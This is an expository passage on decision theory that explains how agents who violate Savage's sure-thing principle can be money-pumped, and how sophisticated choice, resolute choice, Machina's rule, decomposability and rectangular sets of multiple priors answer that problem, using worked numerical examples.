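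1. The trader offers to replace $g$ with $f$. After the fee, the agent would hold (8.9, −0.1, −0.1), which it values at 1.4. This is more than 1.33, so it accepts.
2. The agent learns whether $A$ occurred. If the state is 3, there are no more offers, and the agent has lost 0.1.
3. If $A$ occurred, the trader offers to change $f$ back to $g$ for another 0.1. The agent values what it holds at 2.15 and what it would get at 3.8, so it accepts again.

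The agent ends up with (3.8, 3.8, −0.1), which is worse in every state than the (4, 4, 0) it started with. The trader could have charged more, up to about 0.17 for the first swap and 1.75 for the second.

This agent is *naive*. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) defines a naive agent as one that picks the plan with the best result and starts to carry it out without considering whether it will later depart from the plan. Here the best plan is to swap once and keep $f$, but the agent does not keep $f$.

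A *sophisticated* agent works backward from the end. It foresees that it will swap back if $A$ occurs, so accepting the first offer would leave it with (3.8, 3.8, −0.1), which it values at only 1.2. It therefore declines and keeps (4, 4, 0). The trader gets nothing, but the agent would rather have paid 0.1 for $f$ and kept it, a plan it values at 1.4. It passes up that plan because it cannot count on itself to carry it out.

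The same thing can happen when an agent does not know the probabilities. In Siniscalchi's example, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are amber and the rest are blue or green in unknown proportion. The agent values each bet at its lowest expected payment over all possible mixtures. It can wait or take a safe option that pays ½ if the ball is amber or blue. If it waits and learns that the ball is not green, it must bet 1 on amber or blue. If the ball is green, the agent gets 1 whatever it chooses.

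| Plan | Value when planning |
|---|---|
| Wait, then bet on blue | 2/3 |
| Take the safe option | 1/2 |
| Wait, then bet on amber | 1/3 |

The agent would most like to wait and then bet on blue, because that plan is certain to win on 60 of the 90 balls. But after learning that the ball is not green, it values the bet on amber at 1/3 and the bet on blue at 0, since there may be no blue balls. A sophisticated agent expects this and takes the safe option.

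Siniscalchi also shows how an observer could recognize sophistication from the agent's present preferences alone. Suppose the agent values waiting with both bets available as much as waiting with only amber available, although it would much prefer waiting with only blue available. Then it must expect to choose amber. Likewise, we could ask the cautious agent what it would pay today for the right to choose between $f$ and $g$ after learning $A$, with 0 in state 3. It would pay up to 1.5 if it were naive, but only 1.33 if it were sophisticated.

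### A pump for agents that look ahead

An agent can be rational and still be exploited by someone who knows more than it does. Gustafsson therefore sets a higher standard for money pumps. An otherwise rational agent must end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew from the start what choices it would face. The trader's scheme above does not meet this standard, because an agent that uses its knowledge of the scheme avoids the loss.

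Gustafsson describes another scheme that does catch such an agent. It targets violations of independence, the counterpart of P2 for known probabilities, and it works on the cautious agent with the same numbers. This time the agent starts with $f$ on $A$, the act (9, 0, 0). If $A$ occurs, the trader will offer to exchange $f$ for $g$ at no charge. Before the agent learns anything, the trader offers to cancel that exchange for a fee of 0.1.

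The sophisticated agent knows that it would accept the exchange, so if it refuses to pay, it will end up with (4, 4, 0), which it values at 1.33. If it pays, it gets (8.9, −0.1, −0.1), which it values at 1.4, so it pays. But it could have kept (9, 0, 0) for free by turning down both offers.

The naive agent does better here. It plans to turn down both offers, turns down the first, and then accepts the exchange. It has abandoned its plan, but it has paid nothing, and (4, 4, 0) is better than (9, 0, 0) in state 2.

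| Scheme | Start | Naive agent ends with | Sophisticated agent ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap to $f$, then back to $g$ | (4, 4, 0) | (3.8, 3.8, −0.1) | (4, 4, 0) |
| Pay to cancel the exchange | (9, 0, 0) | (4, 4, 0) | (8.9, −0.1, −0.1) |

The second scheme relies on the agent preferring $g$ to $f$ once it knows $A$. Someone who makes the Allais choices may have no such preference about tickets 1 to 11 alone. Gustafsson has a separate pump for this case, which we can illustrate with the four Allais bets. A fair coin decides whether a person gets bet II or bet III. After the coin lands, she can pay 2,000 dollars to exchange II for I, or III for IV. She strictly prefers I to II and IV to III, so suppose she would pay in either case.

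Before the toss, however, she can foresee that she will spend 2,000 dollars on exchanges that leave her chances unchanged. A toss between II and III gives her a 5 percent chance of 2.5 million dollars, a 50 percent chance of 500,000 and a 45 percent chance of nothing, and so does a toss between I and IV. So if someone offers to cancel the exchanges for 1,000 dollars, she accepts, although she could have refused every offer and paid nothing.

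The Ellsberg choices lead to the same result. A coin toss between betting on "black" and betting on "red or yellow" gives an even chance of winning whichever ball is drawn, and so does a coin toss between "red" and "black or yellow".

Pawitan and Lee's argument against the Allais choices depends on the assumption that someone who prefers each part of a package prefers the whole. The coin makes this assumption unnecessary, because the person ends up with only one bet. Gustafsson assumes instead that she prefers one gamble to another if the other offers the same chances of the same prizes, minus a fee. The philosopher Lara Buchak, who defends the Allais choices, accepts a stronger principle than this.

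A more disputed assumption is Gustafsson's *Decision-Tree Separability*, on which whether an option is rational at some point in a tree does not depend on parts of the tree that the agent can no longer reach. This turns branch-independence into a rule of rationality. A resolute agent, which carries out its earlier plan, rejects the assumption and would turn down every offer in Gustafsson's schemes. The pumps therefore show that violating P2 is costly for agents that judge their remaining options afresh, but not that every agent must judge them that way.

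### Turning down free information

A sophisticated agent that violates P2 may also prefer not to know things. Suppose the cautious agent must choose between $f$ and $g$ on $A$, with a payoff of 0 in state 3, and someone offers to tell it beforehand whether $A$ occurred. If it declines, it chooses $f$, which it values at 1.5. If it accepts, it will choose $g$ when $A$ occurs, a plan it now values at only 1.33. So it declines, and it would give up as much as 0.17 to avoid being told.

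*Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* (Wakker, 1988) shows that for any violation of independence, there is a choice in which the agent would turn down free information. Agents that maximize expected utility never have a reason to do this. Wakker hoped that people would see independence as a reasonable requirement, because being willing to accept free information seems reasonable.

Wakker says the argument assumes that the agent will take what it prefers at the later time and can foresee this, but not that it approves in advance. The argument therefore doesn't assume dynamic consistency, which would make it circular. It does require that the information change only the agent's probabilities. Fear of bad news, or the effort of absorbing the information, would be a separate reason to decline it, and Wakker thinks a model should represent such reasons explicitly. He admits that this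 can look circular too, since one could blame any violation of independence on an effect the model left out.

The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, narrows Wakker's conclusion. The argument uses a single chance event that affects both options, such as one throw of a die. If each option depends on its own die, knowing both results can help the agent pick the option that turned out better, so it may welcome the information despite violating independence. Such an agent will therefore refuse information in some situations but not all.

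In the same commentaries, the economist David Kelsey questions whether refusal is irrational. He imagines someone who may carry a gene that causes death at around age 40 and who declines to be tested, even though the result would not affect any decision. Wakker answers that if the result affected neither her actions nor her utility, she should be indifferent to the test. Kelsey's example is persuasive because knowing would make her life worse. The cautious agent has no such reason to refuse. It would not mind learning whether $A$ occurred if its choice were already fixed, so it refuses in order to avoid its own later decision.

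Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, objects to how these arguments describe learning. In his example, an investor in a drug company has preferences that match Ellsberg's choices. She knows that the company's trials have a one-third chance of showing regular performance, but not how the remaining probability divides between good and bad performance. The standard argument assumes that she expects to learn only whether performance is bad. But the company might instead report whether performance is good, give full details, or say nothing. Her present preference then does not correspond to any single later one, so it need not conflict with the preference she would have after learning that performance is not bad.

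Hill also proves that if the investor expects exactly the information in the standard argument, dynamic consistency restricts her present beliefs to a form that does not lead to Ellsberg's choices. On this account, agents turn down information only when accepting it would interfere with other information they expected to receive, so the information is not really free.

This is a good defense of people whose present preferences already account for what they expect to learn. It does not help the cautious agent, which applies the same rule whatever it expects to learn. The agent prefers $f$ to $g$ on $A$ even when told that it will next learn whether $A$ occurred.

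### Whether a reversal is a fault

The money-pump arguments rely on the assumption that something is wrong with an agent whose choices at different times together produce a loss. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Brian Hedden rejects this assumption. A time-slice is a person at a single moment. Hedden holds that the attitudes a person ought to have at one time do not depend directly on the attitudes that person has at other times. He also holds that a person should treat beliefs about their own past or future attitudes the same way as beliefs about other people's attitudes.

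Hedden supports this view with puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a machine in New York scans a traveler, destroys her body and creates an exact copy in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the traveler. But we can work out what a copy ought to believe from its evidence alone. Hedden concludes that the requirements of rationality should not refer to personal identity.

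Hedden then considers a person who thinks a hypothesis is 75 percent likely if $E$ is true, but will consider it only 65 percent likely after learning $E$. Before and after the news, a bookmaker can offer this person bets that each look fair at the time but together lose 5 dollars whatever happens. Hedden compares the earlier and later selves to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each prisoner does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both are better off if neither betrays than if both do. We do not usually conclude that either prisoner is irrational, and Hedden argues that it begs the question to judge two time-slices of one person differently.

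Hedden rules out random changes in belief by proposing that there is one rational set of starting probabilities and that people should always believe what those probabilities imply given all their current evidence. As long as people never lose evidence, their beliefs will change as Bayes's rule requires. Following Hedden's proposal would protect his bettor from the bookmaker, but it would not protect the cautious agent, which already updates in this way. Rules for what to believe at each moment can therefore make beliefs consistent over time without preventing preference reversals.

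On a personal blog, DiGiovanni applies time-slice rationality to decisions to argue that rationality does not require dynamic consistency. On this view, the later self chooses only its present action, not the whole sequence, and should choose what is best given its present evidence. If the sequence leads to a sure loss, that loss results from two agents' decisions, and neither agent fully controls it.

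DiGiovanni argues that an intention formed by the earlier self does not oblige the later self to follow it, any more than endorsing a social norm obliges other people to observe it. The original plan was the best policy, but only from the point of view of an earlier self who was uncertain about something the later self now knows, so its having been best does not oblige the later self either. For the cautious agent, the plan to take $f$ was worth 1.5 only in a calculation that included state 3. DiGiovanni does allow the earlier self to turn down an offer because it can predict what the later self will do, so the view recommends sophisticated choice.

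Gustafsson answers the comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma by pointing out that the two prisoners want different things, and that there would be no dilemma if they didn't. In a money pump, the agent has the same preferences throughout, and each later self knows what the earlier ones chose. These selves should therefore be able to avoid a result that is worse for all of them.

The cautious agent always prefers a sure 4 to an even chance of 9 or 0, so in one sense its preferences stay the same. But its earlier self wants $f$ if $A$ occurs and its later self wants $g$, so Hedden could say that the two selves want different things. Their evidence does not explain this difference by itself, because an agent that maximizes expected utility also learns $A$, and its earlier and later selves still agree on what to do in that case. The cautious agent's selves disagree because of the rule they share,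 and giving either of them more information about the scheme would not make them agree. Hedden can still deny that a rule with this effect is irrational.

That denial does not remove the practical problem. Huttegger and Rothfus (2021), in *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice*, note that even someone who doubts that rationality requires dynamic consistency may have practical reasons to arrange her attitudes to avoid exploitation. When it plans, the cautious agent can see that its later choice will be worse by a sixth of a point by its present standards. Under time-slice rationality, it should act on its present preferences, and these give it a reason to prevent the reversal if it can.

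## Avoiding reversal by keeping to the earlier plan

The cautious agent plans to take $f$ if $A$ occurs but prefers $g$ once it learns $A$, because it then drops state 3 from its calculation. If it kept state 3, it would still prefer $f$. An agent that keeps ruled-out states in its calculation gives up branch-independence, but it can violate P2 without reversing a preference.

### Risks the agent has already run

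Machina (1989) defended this way of choosing in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*. Lotito explains in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* that Machina treats a risk the agent ran but that did not come about as "consumed" rather than irrelevant, so the agent's later choices should take account of it as its original preferences did.

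Write $\succ_{A,h}$ for the agent's preference after it learns $A$, when it would have received $h$ outside $A$. The rule is then

$$f \succ_{A,h} g \iff f_A h \succ g_A h$$

The right-hand side is the preference the agent had when it planned, so the agent is dynamically consistent by construction. If state 3 would have paid 0, the cautious agent still compares (9, 0, 0), worth 1.5, with (4, 4, 0), worth 1.33, after learning $A$, and it keeps $f$. If state 3 would have paid 10, it compares (9, 0, 10), worth 3.17, with (4, 4, 10), worth 5, and takes $g$, even though it has the same information and options in both cases.

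The trader from the previous section can no longer exploit this agent. In the first scheme, the agent pays 0.1 to exchange $g$ for $f$ but refuses to change back, because that would lower the value of its whole act from 1.4 to 1.2. In the second scheme, it turns down both offers and keeps (9, 0, 0). It also has no reason to avoid free information, because it takes $f$ with or without being told whether $A$ occurred.

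The rule also lets someone carry out the Allais choices in two stages. Suppose she learns that the winning ticket is one of tickets 1 to 11 and must choose between $500,000 for sure and a 10/11 chance of $2.5 million. She takes the sure $500,000 if tickets 12 to 100 would have paid $500,000, and the gamble if they would have paid nothing.

Gustafsson reports an example that Machina used to make it plausible to care about tickets that can no longer win. A mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than just pick one. The coin comes up heads, for Abigail. The mother now prefers to give the treat to Abigail, apparently because Benjamin would have received it on tails. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness. Getting a treat by a fair toss and getting it by favoritism are different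 outcomes, so her preference does not depend on the tails branch as such. The cautious agent can't use this example to defend itself, because it cares only about the amounts.

### The resolute agent

The philosopher Edward McClennen developed a similar model in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. In it, a resolute agent adopts the plan that is best at the start and carries it out, even when it would choose differently if it faced the remaining options as a new problem. Lotito considers the two models substantially equivalent, although Machina and McClennen formalize them differently.

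One of McClennen's examples compares the resolute agent with the naive and sophisticated agents. The agent can enter a lottery or take a substitute. The lottery has a 66 percent chance of paying nothing and a 34 percent chance of giving the agent a choice between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 with probability 33/34 and nothing otherwise. The substitute has a 34 percent chance of paying $2,401 and pays $1 otherwise. The cautious agent, applying its rule to the stated probabilities, has the preferences that the example requires.

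| Plan | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Enter, then take the gamble | 412.5 |
| Take the substitute | 409.0 |
| Enter, then take the certain 2,400 | 408.0 |

If the agent enters and reaches the second choice, it much prefers the certain 2,400 to the gamble, which is worth about 1,213 under its rule. A naive agent enters intending to gamble, then takes the 2,400. The plan it ends up following has the same probabilities as the substitute it turned down but pays one dollar less. A sophisticated agent foresees this and takes the substitute. A resolute agent enters and gambles. The resolute agent does best by the preferences that all three have at the start.

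Lotito shows that anyone who makes the Allais choices must give up dynamic consistency, reduction or branch-independence. Naive agents give up dynamic consistency. Sophisticated agents give up reduction, because they reject a plan that they would accept if a machine carried it out for them. Resolute agents give up branch-independence, which lets them treat choosing a plan step by step as equivalent to choosing it all at once.

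### Plans that are stable but not best

A resolute agent needs a good plan. In *The 'Sure-Thing Principle' and the Optimality of Consistent Plans*, Grant, Roorda and Yang (2022) ask when an agent that keeps to its plan in every branch can be sure the plan is the best available.

In their model, the agent learns which of several cells contains the true state and then picks an act from a fixed menu. A plan $b$ specifies which act to pick in each cell. Since it determines an outcome for every state, $b$ is itself an act. In a cell $R$, the agent ranks the acts on the menu with the rest of the plan as a baseline:

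$$f \succeq_R^b g \iff f_R b \succeq g_R b$$

A plan is *consistent* if, in every cell, the act it specifies is at least as good as any other act on the menu by this ranking. The agent then never wants to depart from the plan in one cell while keeping the rest of it.

Grant and colleagues first prove that every plan that is optimal in advance is consistent. Changing an optimal plan in one cell gives another available plan, which cannot be better than the original. By the definition above, the agent has no reason to make the change when it reaches that cell. This holds whether or not the agent satisfies P2.

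The converse can fail. Suppose four states are equally likely and the cautious agent will learn whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. In each pair it can choose $f$, which pays 9 in the pair's first state and 0 in its second, or $g$, which pays 4 in both.

| Choice on {1, 2} | Choice on {3, 4} | Outcomes | Average | Worst | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | $f$ | (9, 0, 9, 0) | 4.50 | 0 | 2.250 |
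| $f$ | $g$ | (9, 0, 4, 4) | 4.25 | 0 | 2.125 |
| $g$ | $f$ | (4, 4, 9, 0) | 4.25 | 0 | 2.125 |
| $g$ | $g$ | (4, 4, 4, 4) | 4.00 | 4 | 4.000 |

Suppose the agent's plan is to choose $f$ in both pairs. After learning {1, 2}, it considers changing to $g$. The plan for {3, 4} still includes an outcome of 0, so the change would lower the average without raising the worst outcome, and the plan's value would fall from 2.25 to 2.125. The same reasoning applies after learning {3, 4}. The agent therefore sticks to $f$ whichever pair it learns, although choosing $g$ in both would be worth 4.

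An agent that compares all four plans at the start chooses $g$ in both pairs and does not later want to depart from that plan. The problem arises if the agent starts with the worse plan, perhaps because someone else assigned it, and reconsiders it one branch at a time. Gustafsson's reply to Hedden relied on each later self knowing what the earlier ones chose. Here the two later selves exist in different branches, so neither can respond to what the other does.

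### Decomposability

The condition that rules out such traps is *decomposability*. For all acts $f$ and $g$ and every event $R$ that the agent might learn:

$$f \succeq g_R f \ \text{ and } \ f \succeq f_R g \;\Rightarrow\; f \succeq g$$

If changing $f$ to $g$ on $R$ alone is no improvement, and changing it outside $R$ alone is no improvement, then changing it everywhere is no improvement. Grant, Kajii and Polak introduced this condition in *Decomposable Choice under Uncertainty* (2000) as another way to formalize Savage's story about the businessman. He initially plans to buy the property whoever wins the election. He would not want to change that plan for a Democratic win alone or for a Republican win alone, so he should not want to change it for both. Each comparison starts from the original plan, whereas the second comparison in the derivation from P2 starts from a plan that already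 includes the first change.

Grant and colleagues prove that, for an agent that ranks acts by the baseline rule, every consistent plan is optimal in advance if and only if the agent's preferences are decomposable.

The proof that decomposability is necessary generalizes the four-state example. If decomposability fails, there are acts $f$ and $g$ and an event $R$ such that $g$ is better than $f$, but switching from $f$ to $g$ only when $R$ occurs, or only when it doesn't, is no improvement. Suppose the agent chooses between $f$ and $g$ after learning whether $R$ occurred. The plan to choose $f$ in both cases is then consistent but not optimal.

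To prove that decomposability is sufficient, take a consistent plan $b$ and any other available plan $c$. Let $c^k$ be the plan that follows $c$ in the first $k$ cells and $b$ in the rest.

1. Because $b$ is consistent, $b \succeq c^1$.
2. Suppose that $b \succeq c^k$, and let $R$ be the next cell. Changing $b$ to $c$ on $R$ alone is no improvement, because $b$ is consistent. Changing it on the first $k$ cells alone gives $c^k$, which is no improvement by assumption.
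3. The plan $c^{k+1}$ combines these two changes, so decomposability gives $b \succeq c^{k+1}$.

Repeating the step for every cell gives $b \succeq c$.

P2 implies decomposability. If $f \succeq g_R f$, then by P2 we can replace $f$ with $g$ outside $R$ on both sides, which gives $f_R g \succeq g$. If we also have $f \succeq f_R g$, then $f \succeq g$ by transitivity.

Decomposability does not imply P2. Grant and colleagues describe an investor who will choose between a wind farm and a small nuclear reactor after a presidential election. She thinks the Republican has an 11 percent chance of winning and the Democrat 89 percent. The wind farm earns 1 billion dollars whoever wins. If the Republican wins, the reactor earns 5 billion with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. If the Democrat wins, it earns either 5 billion or nothing, and she has no idea how likely each is, so she assumes the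 worst.

She is also averse to disappointment. The value $W$ of a plan is the number at which her possible gains above $W$ balance her possible shortfalls below it, when each gain counts half as much as a shortfall of the same size. Suppose profits of 0, 1 and 5 billion have utilities of 0, 0.87 and 1.

| If the Republican wins | If the Democrat wins | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Wind farm | Wind farm | 0.870 |
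| Reactor | Wind farm | 0.866 |
| Reactor | Reactor | 0.053 |
| Wind farm | Reactor | 0.051 |

She violates P2. If a Republican wins, she prefers the wind farm when she would also build one after a Democratic win, but the reactor when she would build a reactor after a Democratic win. This is the Allais pattern, since the wind farm is attractive when it makes her profit certain. But only the first plan is consistent, because a single change improves each of the others. Her preferences are decomposable in general, so unlike the cautious agent, she can never get stuck with an inferior plan.

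The two agents differ in how they value mixtures. According to *Decomposable Choice under Uncertainty*, if an agent's preferences depend only on probabilities, decomposability is equivalent to *betweenness*, the condition that a random mixture of two gambles is never better than both or worse than both. The cautious agent violates this condition. It values an even chance of 9 or 0 at 2.25 and a certain 4 at 4, but it values an even mixture of the two at 2.125, which is less than either. That mixture is the plan that chooses $f$ in one pair and $g$ in the other.

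Decomposability also makes good plans easier to find. The agent can start with any plan, go through the cells one at a time, make any change that improves the plan, and stop after a full round without changes. Grant and colleagues show that under decomposability this procedure always ends at an optimal plan. If the agent has two options in each of 20 cells, it needs 20 comparisons to check whether a plan is optimal. Without decomposability, it might have to compare the plan with all 1,048,575 others.

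### Avoiding exploitation without independence

The 2026 LessWrong post *On The Independence Axiom* uses resolute choice to argue that rational agents need not maximize expected utility. Its author compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to derive from his other axioms before discovering consistent geometries without it. Hammond's premises imply independence, but the author argues that an agent needs only one of them, dynamic consistency, to avoid exploitation. On this argument, independence is sufficient but not necessary for avoiding exploitation.

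The post originally claimed that sophisticated agents are also immune to money pumps. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out in a comment that such agents can still pay for something they could have kept for free, as the cautious agent does in the trader's second scheme. The author added a correction, and the case against independence now depends more on resolute choice.

In a sequel, the author states the protection as a theorem. Suppose an agent foresees all of a finite decision tree. It ranks complete plans by any rule that prefers one plan to another if the first does at least as well in every state and better in some state, and then it carries out a best plan. If refusing every offer is one of the available plans, no series of trades in the tree can leave the agent worse off in every state than refusing would. The author describes the proofs in the sequel's appendix as unverified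 and says that AI generated many parts of it. But this result is easy to check, because a plan that did worse than refusal in every state would rank below refusal, so the agent would not choose it.

The theorem covers only offers that the agent foresees, because a plan contains no instructions for an offer the agent did not expect. Machina's rule still applies to unexpected offers, because it compares whole acts. If the cautious agent holds (8.9, −0.1, −0.1) and is unexpectedly offered a change from $f$ back to $g$ for 0.1, it still refuses. The theorem also rules out only losses that occur in every state. The plan (9, 0, 9, 0) pays more than (4, 4, 4, 4) in two states, so an agent stuck with it has not suffered a sure loss.

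The post's main example of a resolute agent comes from *ergodicity economics*, a research program associated with Ole Peters. This agent maximizes the long-run growth rate of its wealth. When gains and losses are proportional to wealth, this means maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth, and when they are fixed amounts, it means maximizing expected wealth. The author argues that such an agent violates independence because its attitude to a gamble depends on the process the gamble belongs to. A commenter replies that the example does not yet support the argument. Agents that maximize expected utility also carry out their plans, so the author would need a case in which an agent keeps to its plan even though re-evaluating its remaining options would favor departing from it. The cautious agent with (9, 0, 0) is such a case.

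### Objections to resolute choice

The same commenter argues that an agent that ignores branch-independence gives up money it could have had, which is also the objection to being pumped. After learning $A$, the cautious agent values $g$ at 4 and $f$ at 2.25 under its ordinary rule, so it gives up 1.75 by keeping to $f$. When it made the plan, $f$ was better by only a sixth of a point.

Gustafsson presses the objection by considering a resolute agent that, when the time comes to act, prefers $g$ but takes $f$ anyway. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because the agent's preferences are supposed to include everything it cares about. David Gauthier defended such a choice by arguing that following the plan can be better than never having adopted it. Gustafsson answers that this comparison is no longer relevant once $A$ has occurred, because the agent's alternative is now to take $g$, which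 it prefers.

The agent might instead change its preferences when it adopts the plan, or make itself unable to depart from the plan, as Odysseus did by having himself tied to the mast. Gustafsson replies that an agent that must change its preferences to avoid exploitation has given up defending the original ones. Both methods also add an option that the original problem lacked, and this option may have a cost. In the trader's second scheme, binding itself to $f$ at a cost of $c$ would leave the cautious agent with an act worth $1.5 - c$, while paying the trader 0.1 leaves it with one worth 1.4. The agent therefore still pays the trader if binding itself costs more than 0.1.

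A third possibility is that the agent cares about keeping to its plans, so that "9 or 0, as planned" is a different prospect from "9 or 0". Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about this for its own sake. Having once decided on $f$ gives the agent no reason to take $f$ now if the reasons for that decision no longer apply. Similarly, a lost chance to keep something for free is a sunk cost and should not affect what the agent does next. Robert Nozick disputed the general view that people should ignore sunk costs.

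Gustafsson also considers a weaker form of resoluteness, in which the agent follows its plan unless it prefers not to. This can help an agent that is indifferent between its options or cannot compare them. It does not help the cautious agent, which strictly prefers $g$ when it looks only at states 1 and 2.

Thornley raised the first two of these objections in the discussion of *On The Independence Axiom*. Its author replied that the agent's preferences concern the whole course of events and never change. On this view, the agent acts on its preferences at every point and does not need to revise them. One can say the same of the cautious agent if it follows Machina's rule. It prefers (9, 0, 0) to (4, 4, 0) both before and after learning $A$, and the comparison between 4 and 2.25 belongs to a problem it does not face.

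This is a good answer to the charge of acting against one's preferences, but it leaves open whether a payment in a state that the agent has ruled out can be a reason to choose $f$. Machina's rule allows such reasons, while Gustafsson's principle of Decision-Tree Separability excludes them. Since money pumps do not work on an agent that follows Machina's rule, anyone who rejects the rule has to argue directly that what might have happened should not matter.

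Deciding how far back the agent should look is also difficult. Suppose that, before it faced the choice between $f$ and $g$, the cautious agent had escaped a fourth state that would have paid −100. If it still counts that state, its worst outcome is −100 whatever it chooses now, so only the average matters. It then prefers $f$ to $g$ even when state 3 pays 10. Unless an outcome below −100 were possible, it would also ignore the worst case in every later choice and behave as if it were not cautious at all.

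The agent could avoid this by restarting the calculation later and ignoring everything it had ruled out by then. But its preferences could reverse when it restarts, as they did when it dropped state 3. A resolute agent that violates P2 therefore needs a fixed starting point and a record of what it would have received in every branch it has since ruled out. An agent that maximizes expected utility needs neither, because the terms for those branches are the same whatever it does next.

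## Avoiding reversal when only certain facts can be learned

Machina's rule prevents reversals by making the agent's later preferences fit its plan. An agent can instead make its plan fit its later preferences. It then keeps both dynamic consistency and branch-independence, but only for a fixed *information schedule*, which lists in advance what the agent might learn at each step.

The cautious agent plans in this way when it works backward from its later values, as in the earlier example with (9, 0, 10). Suppose it will first learn whether the state is in {1, 2} and then the exact state. Let $f$ again pay 9 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, while $g$ pays 4 in both. After learning {1, 2}, the agent will value $f$ at 2.25 and $g$ at 4. If state 3 pays 0, choosing $f$ therefore gives (2.25, 2.25, 0), worth 0.75, and choosing $g$ gives (4, 4, 0), worth 1.33. If state 3 pays 10, $f$ is worth 3.54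 and $g$ is worth 5. The agent plans to take $g$ whatever state 3 pays, and it still prefers $g$ after learning {1, 2}.

The trader's schemes also fail. An agent that starts with $g$ refuses to pay for $f$. An agent that starts with $f$ gladly accepts the free exchange and will not pay to cancel it.

This agent obeys P2 on {1, 2}, because the choice there affects today's value only through one number, and today's value rises with that number. It can still violate P2 on other events. Suppose it chooses between an act that yields 0 in state 2 and 10 in state 3, and an act that yields 4 in both.

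| Payment in state 1 | Value with 0 in state 2 and 10 in state 3 | Value with 4 in both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 3.75 | 4.50 |

The preference on {2, 3} depends on the outcome in state 1, which violates P2. But {2, 3} is not on the schedule, so no later preference conflicts with the plan. The argument from dynamic consistency and branch-independence to P2 applies to one event at a time, so it establishes P2 only for events that the agent might learn.

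### Recursive multiple priors

Economists have developed this approach mainly for agents without definite probabilities. In the *multiple priors* model, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler introduced in 1989, an agent has a set $C$ of probability assignments, or priors, and values an act at its lowest expected utility over the set:

$$V(f) = \min_{p \in C} \mathbb{E}_p[u(f)]$$

The cautious agent's rule has this form because half the average plus half the worst outcome equals the lowest expected outcome over all priors that give each of the three states a probability of at least one sixth. These minimums add up to one half, and the expected outcome is lowest when the other half goes to the worst state.

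When a multiple-priors agent learns that an event has occurred, it can update each prior by Bayes's rule and take the worst case again. Sarin and Wakker (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*, showed that such an agent can be dynamically consistent and branch-independent while using the same family of rules at every stage. They found that an agent using either of two other families, one of which is the betweenness models, can meet these conditions only if it departs from expected utility in at most one stage.

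Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, identified the condition that the set of priors must meet. They fix the information schedule throughout and assume that the agent has multiple-priors preferences at every stage. They prove that these preferences are dynamically consistent exactly when the set is *rectangular* and the agent updates each prior by Bayes's rule. For a schedule with one step, whose cells are $E_1, \dots, E_n$, a set $C$ is rectangular if it contains

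$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_0(E_i)\, p_i(\,\cdot \mid E_i)$$

for every choice of $p_0, p_1, \dots, p_n$ in $C$. In other words, the agent can take the probabilities of the cells from one prior and the probabilities within each cell from others, and the combination must already belong to its set.

Their example is Ellsberg's urn with different colors. Of the 90 balls, 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or green. The agent thinks that between 15 and 45 are blue. One bet pays 1 if the ball drawn is red or green, and another pays 1 if it is blue or green. The first might win on as few as 45 balls, for an expected payoff of 1/2, while the second always wins on 60, for an expected payoff of 2/3. The agent therefore prefers the second.

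Now suppose the agent will first learn whether the ball is green. If it is not, red's share of the remaining balls lies between 2/5 and 2/3. The first bet is then worth 2/5 and the second 1/3, so the agent prefers the first. If the ball is green, both bets pay 1. The agent has reversed its preference because its set of priors is not rectangular. The table shows its two extreme priors, followed by the two combinations missing from the set.

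| Chance of green taken from | Split of red and blue taken from | Red | Blue | Green | Balls that win "red or green" | Balls that win "blue or green" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urn with 15 blue | Urn with 15 blue | 30 | 15 | 45 | 75 | 60 |
| Urn with 45 blue | Urn with 45 blue | 30 | 45 | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Urn with 15 blue | Urn with 45 blue | 18 | 27 | 45 | 63 | 72 |
| Urn with 45 blue | Urn with 15 blue | 50 | 25 | 15 | 65 | 40 |

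If the agent adds these combinations and those in between, the worst case for "red or green" is still 45 balls, but the worst case for "blue or green" drops to 40. The agent now prefers "red or green" from the start, as it will after learning that the ball is not green.

Under the added priors, the urn holds 18 or 50 red balls, although the agent knows that it holds 30. Epstein and Schneider distinguish the probabilities that an agent considers possible from the set that represents its preferences, which also reflects its reasoning backward from later choices. The agent chooses as if there might be 50 red balls, but on this reading it does not believe that there might be. Epstein and Schneider concede that dynamic consistency can be problematic in such a case.

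Whether a set is rectangular depends on the schedule. If the agent will first learn whether the ball is red, its original set is already rectangular, because the chance of red is always one third and the split between blue and green can vary freely. The agent can then make Ellsberg's choices without reversal. Those choices violate P2 on the event "red or blue", which the agent will not learn at the first step.

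### Enlarging a set of beliefs

In *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, Lorenzo Bastianello, José Heleno Faro and Ana Santos study how to repair a set that is not rectangular. They imagine a board of experts, such as epidemiologists advising a prime minister, who share a utility function but disagree about probabilities. If every expert favors the same policy, the board chooses it. Otherwise, the board follows the precautionary principle and judges each policy by the expert most pessimistic about it. Like the agent with the urn, the board can reverse its choice when it learns something.

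Their solution is to add imaginary experts, subject to three requirements:

- The larger board must keep every unanimous judgment the original board made about bets on the events in the schedule.
- It must also keep every judgment that the original board would make unanimously after learning one of those events.
- It must not reach any unanimous judgment that the original board did not share.

Bastianello and colleagues prove that the largest board that meets these requirements is the *rectangular hull* of the original one. It contains every expert one can construct by combining one member's chances for the cells with other members' chances within each cell. With this board, the precautionary principle no longer leads to reversals.

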